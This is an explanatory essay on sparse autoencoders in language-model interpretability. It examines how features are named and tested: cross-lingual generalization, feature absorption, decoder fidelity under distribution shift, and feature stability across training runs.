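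2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training chooses u, c, d and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The second term also includes the length of dᵢ, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength and lengthen the directions to compensate, a loophole like the one in IRM.

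The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAEs captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may leave out as much as 35% of it.

Templeton and colleagues named each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples matched the proposed name. For four features with simple meanings, the texts with the strongest activations matched almost perfectly, and those with weaker activations matched less well. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

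The rated examples came from the SAE's own training data, so a name could score well because of something that merely occurs alongside the concept in that data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where a model must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest that the model is biased. No example from the training data can show which one the neuron represents, but a sentence about a man with another job could.

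### One idea in several languages and media

Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it does not depend on the English words. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every case. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

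They tested another feature by changing one aspect of the input at a time:

| Input | Feature active? | Name it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Python code with "right" misspelt as "rihgt" | Yes | |
| The same mistake in C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python |
| The same misspelling in English prose | No | Misspellings |
| Division by zero, or an invalid input to a function | Yes | Misspellings in code |

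The description "errors in code" fits all four results. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent errors too.

They also intervened on the features. Fixing the error feature at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code, and fixing it at a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When they raised this feature while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns the sum.

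The two interventions that raised a feature are the most informative, because they used code on which that feature is normally inactive, so the results did not follow from the examples used to name it. But Templeton and colleagues chose these features by hand, and they acknowledge that the four simple ones are not representative. They also raised features to several times their normal maximum, where the model may behave differently than in ordinary use.

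Intervening on a feature can also change concepts other than the one it detects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts. The researchers then raised the best feature for each concept value and divided the effect on that value by the total effect on the values of the other three concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and type of SAE. The other three concepts have seven to nine values in total, so a typical side effect was around 15% of the intended effect at a ratio of 0.84 and about half of it at 0.25.

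### A feature that works only in English

If SAE features represent general concepts, a classifier built from them should work better on new data than an ordinary probe does. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each task, they chose the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The ordinary probe was a logistic regression fitted to the raw activations with the same labels.

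Eight of the tasks had shifted test data. Three changed the language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used more extreme tests of grammar and logical entailment. Ordinary probes generally did better than SAE probes on the shifted data. The SAE probes also had no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

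One task was to recognize whether a text mentioned a living room. A single feature, which an automatic method had named "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on their French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The name was too broad, and the narrower "the English phrase 'living room'" would have fitted the original examples equally well.

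They also checked whether the SAE probes failed because they included irrelevant features. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant features themselves had failed to generalize to the shifted data.

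Gemma may still have a general representation of living rooms, because the training objective can favour narrow features. Suppose "living room", "English" and "French" are three perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the phrase in each language is the sum of the "living room" direction and that language's direction. An SAE with one feature per direction needs two features of strength 1 for the English phrase, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between "living room" and "English" reconstructs the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The French phrase scores half as high along that feature's direction as the English one, so a threshold between the two scores makes the feature inactive in French, even though both activations include the "living room" direction.

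*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. In one SAE for a smaller Gemma model, the feature that best matched words starting with "s" missed 682 of them. A feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of these.

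Names can also be too narrow. The feature that best matched words starting with "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing when it was active had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 is high only if the rule selects most of the right items and few wrong ones. A difference in the proportion of positives could explain much of such a drop. A rule that correctly classifies 93% of positives and 93% of negatives has an F1 of 0.93 when the two are equally common, but 0.57 when only 5% of tokens are positive. Testing a name on a balanced sample can therefore hide many false positives.

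The readable names sometimes help. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature distinguishing AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But the ordinary probe could have revealed this cue too, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text.

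In another dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels that were probably wrong. On those examples, it was more accurate than the ordinary probe, which was trained on the faulty labels. Judged by corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate over the whole dataset, so the feature must have done worse on the examples that were originally labeled correctly.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers also reported in 2025 that SAE features did worse than raw activations on tasks with shifted data, according to *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The DeepMind team announced in the title of its post that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

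### A class the dictionary never saw

An SAE can also lose information on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on a vision network's representations of Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. For each category, they ranked the features by F1 and counted an image as a member if the top few features were all active. The best combinations reached an F1 of 0.897 with Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, and 0.752 with the basic design. A linear classifier on the raw representation reached about 0.998.

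That comparison favours the linear classifier, which used the labels to fit a weight for each of the 768 numbers in the representation and was scored on the same images it learned from. The SAE method used labels only to select features. The gap shows that the raw representation separates the categories more clearly than these combinations of features do, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the SAE.

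In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the SAEs' training data, leaving out every photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. With tench in the training data, a single Top-K feature identified it with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of features reached 0.80. For the basic design, leaving out tench lowered the F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. In that case, 94% of the images it selected were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images. Results for the other nine categories hardly changed.

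Features learned from other categories can therefore identify some of the images in a new one. Someone who checked a few of the selected images and named the combination "tench" would be right about almost all of the selected images, but would not notice that the combination had missed two-fifths of the tench images. Tench was the easiest category to separate in the raw representation, so results might be worse for other categories.

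### Explanations that lose fidelity

People usually name a feature based on when it is active, which depends on the encoder. But its effect on the model's output depends on the decoder direction, which may stop fitting the activations when the data change. Lim and colleagues study this problem.

Lim and colleagues compare the main directions along which activations vary in the new data with the main directions of the SAE's dictionary. If each has only one main direction and the angle between them is 30°, projecting the new activations onto the old direction loses sin² 30°, or 25%, of their squared length. For any number of main directions, they prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the two sets of directions. In a small artificial network, the distance and the reconstruction error both grew as they increased the shift in the data.

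Their repair needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new data and no labels. It rotates the dictionary towards the new data's main directions, then refits the decoder and leaves the encoder unchanged. On prompts designed to provoke false answers, replacing GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041 before the repair and 0.002 after it. For the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, the change fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. These comparisons measure how much the repair helps on shifted text, but not how much the shift had reduced fidelity.

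Matching the main directions was not enough. Lim and colleagues also worked with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Their score measured how much the model's output changed after they removed the 32 most important features. For GPT-2, rotating the dictionary alone lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44, although the distance between the main directions dropped to zero. With the refitted decoder, the score rose to 0.96, although some distance remained. The theorem covers projections onto a few directions, whereas a real dictionary has many more features than dimensions and combines only a few features at a time.

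The repair doesn't change which inputs activate each feature or how strongly, but it can change what the feature appears to do. For a prompt that leads to the word "American", three features in the original transcoder together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. With the new decoder, they favoured nationalities by 1.39. A test that checked only when the features were active would have found no difference.

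### Agreement between training runs

All of these tests use the same SAE on different data. Researchers can also retrain the SAE on the same data from different random starting weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose did this in 2025 for Llama 3 8B and found that two SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

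In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The share of stable features depends heavily on the SAE's design. Allowing more active features per token lowered it. The basic type of SAE had 81% stable features at a similar sparsity, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

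The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The automatic descriptions of the unstable features also mentioned word fragments much more often.

Even when individual features don't reappear in another run, the region of the activations they span can. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between features from different sets exceeds 0.67, so none of them match, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run approximated those in other runs well. In such cases, a claim that a region of the activations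 carries certain information can hold across runs even if a claim about one numbered feature does not.

Comparing runs can also expose features whose names mean little. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the features' automatic names could still score highly. But few of these features reappeared from one run to the next, unlike those from the trained model.

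Agreement between runs is evidence that a feature is not an accident of the starting weights and so is worth naming, but it doesn't support any particular name. An English-only feature for living rooms could appear in every run because the sparsity penalty favours it each time, and only a test in another language would reveal that "living rooms" is too broad a name. If a feature responds to the same idea in ten languages, that supports a broad name, even if another run divides the same region differently.

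In both studies of repeated training, every run used the same data in the same order. If all the doctors in that data were male, a feature for "doctor or male" could reappear in all 96 SAEs.
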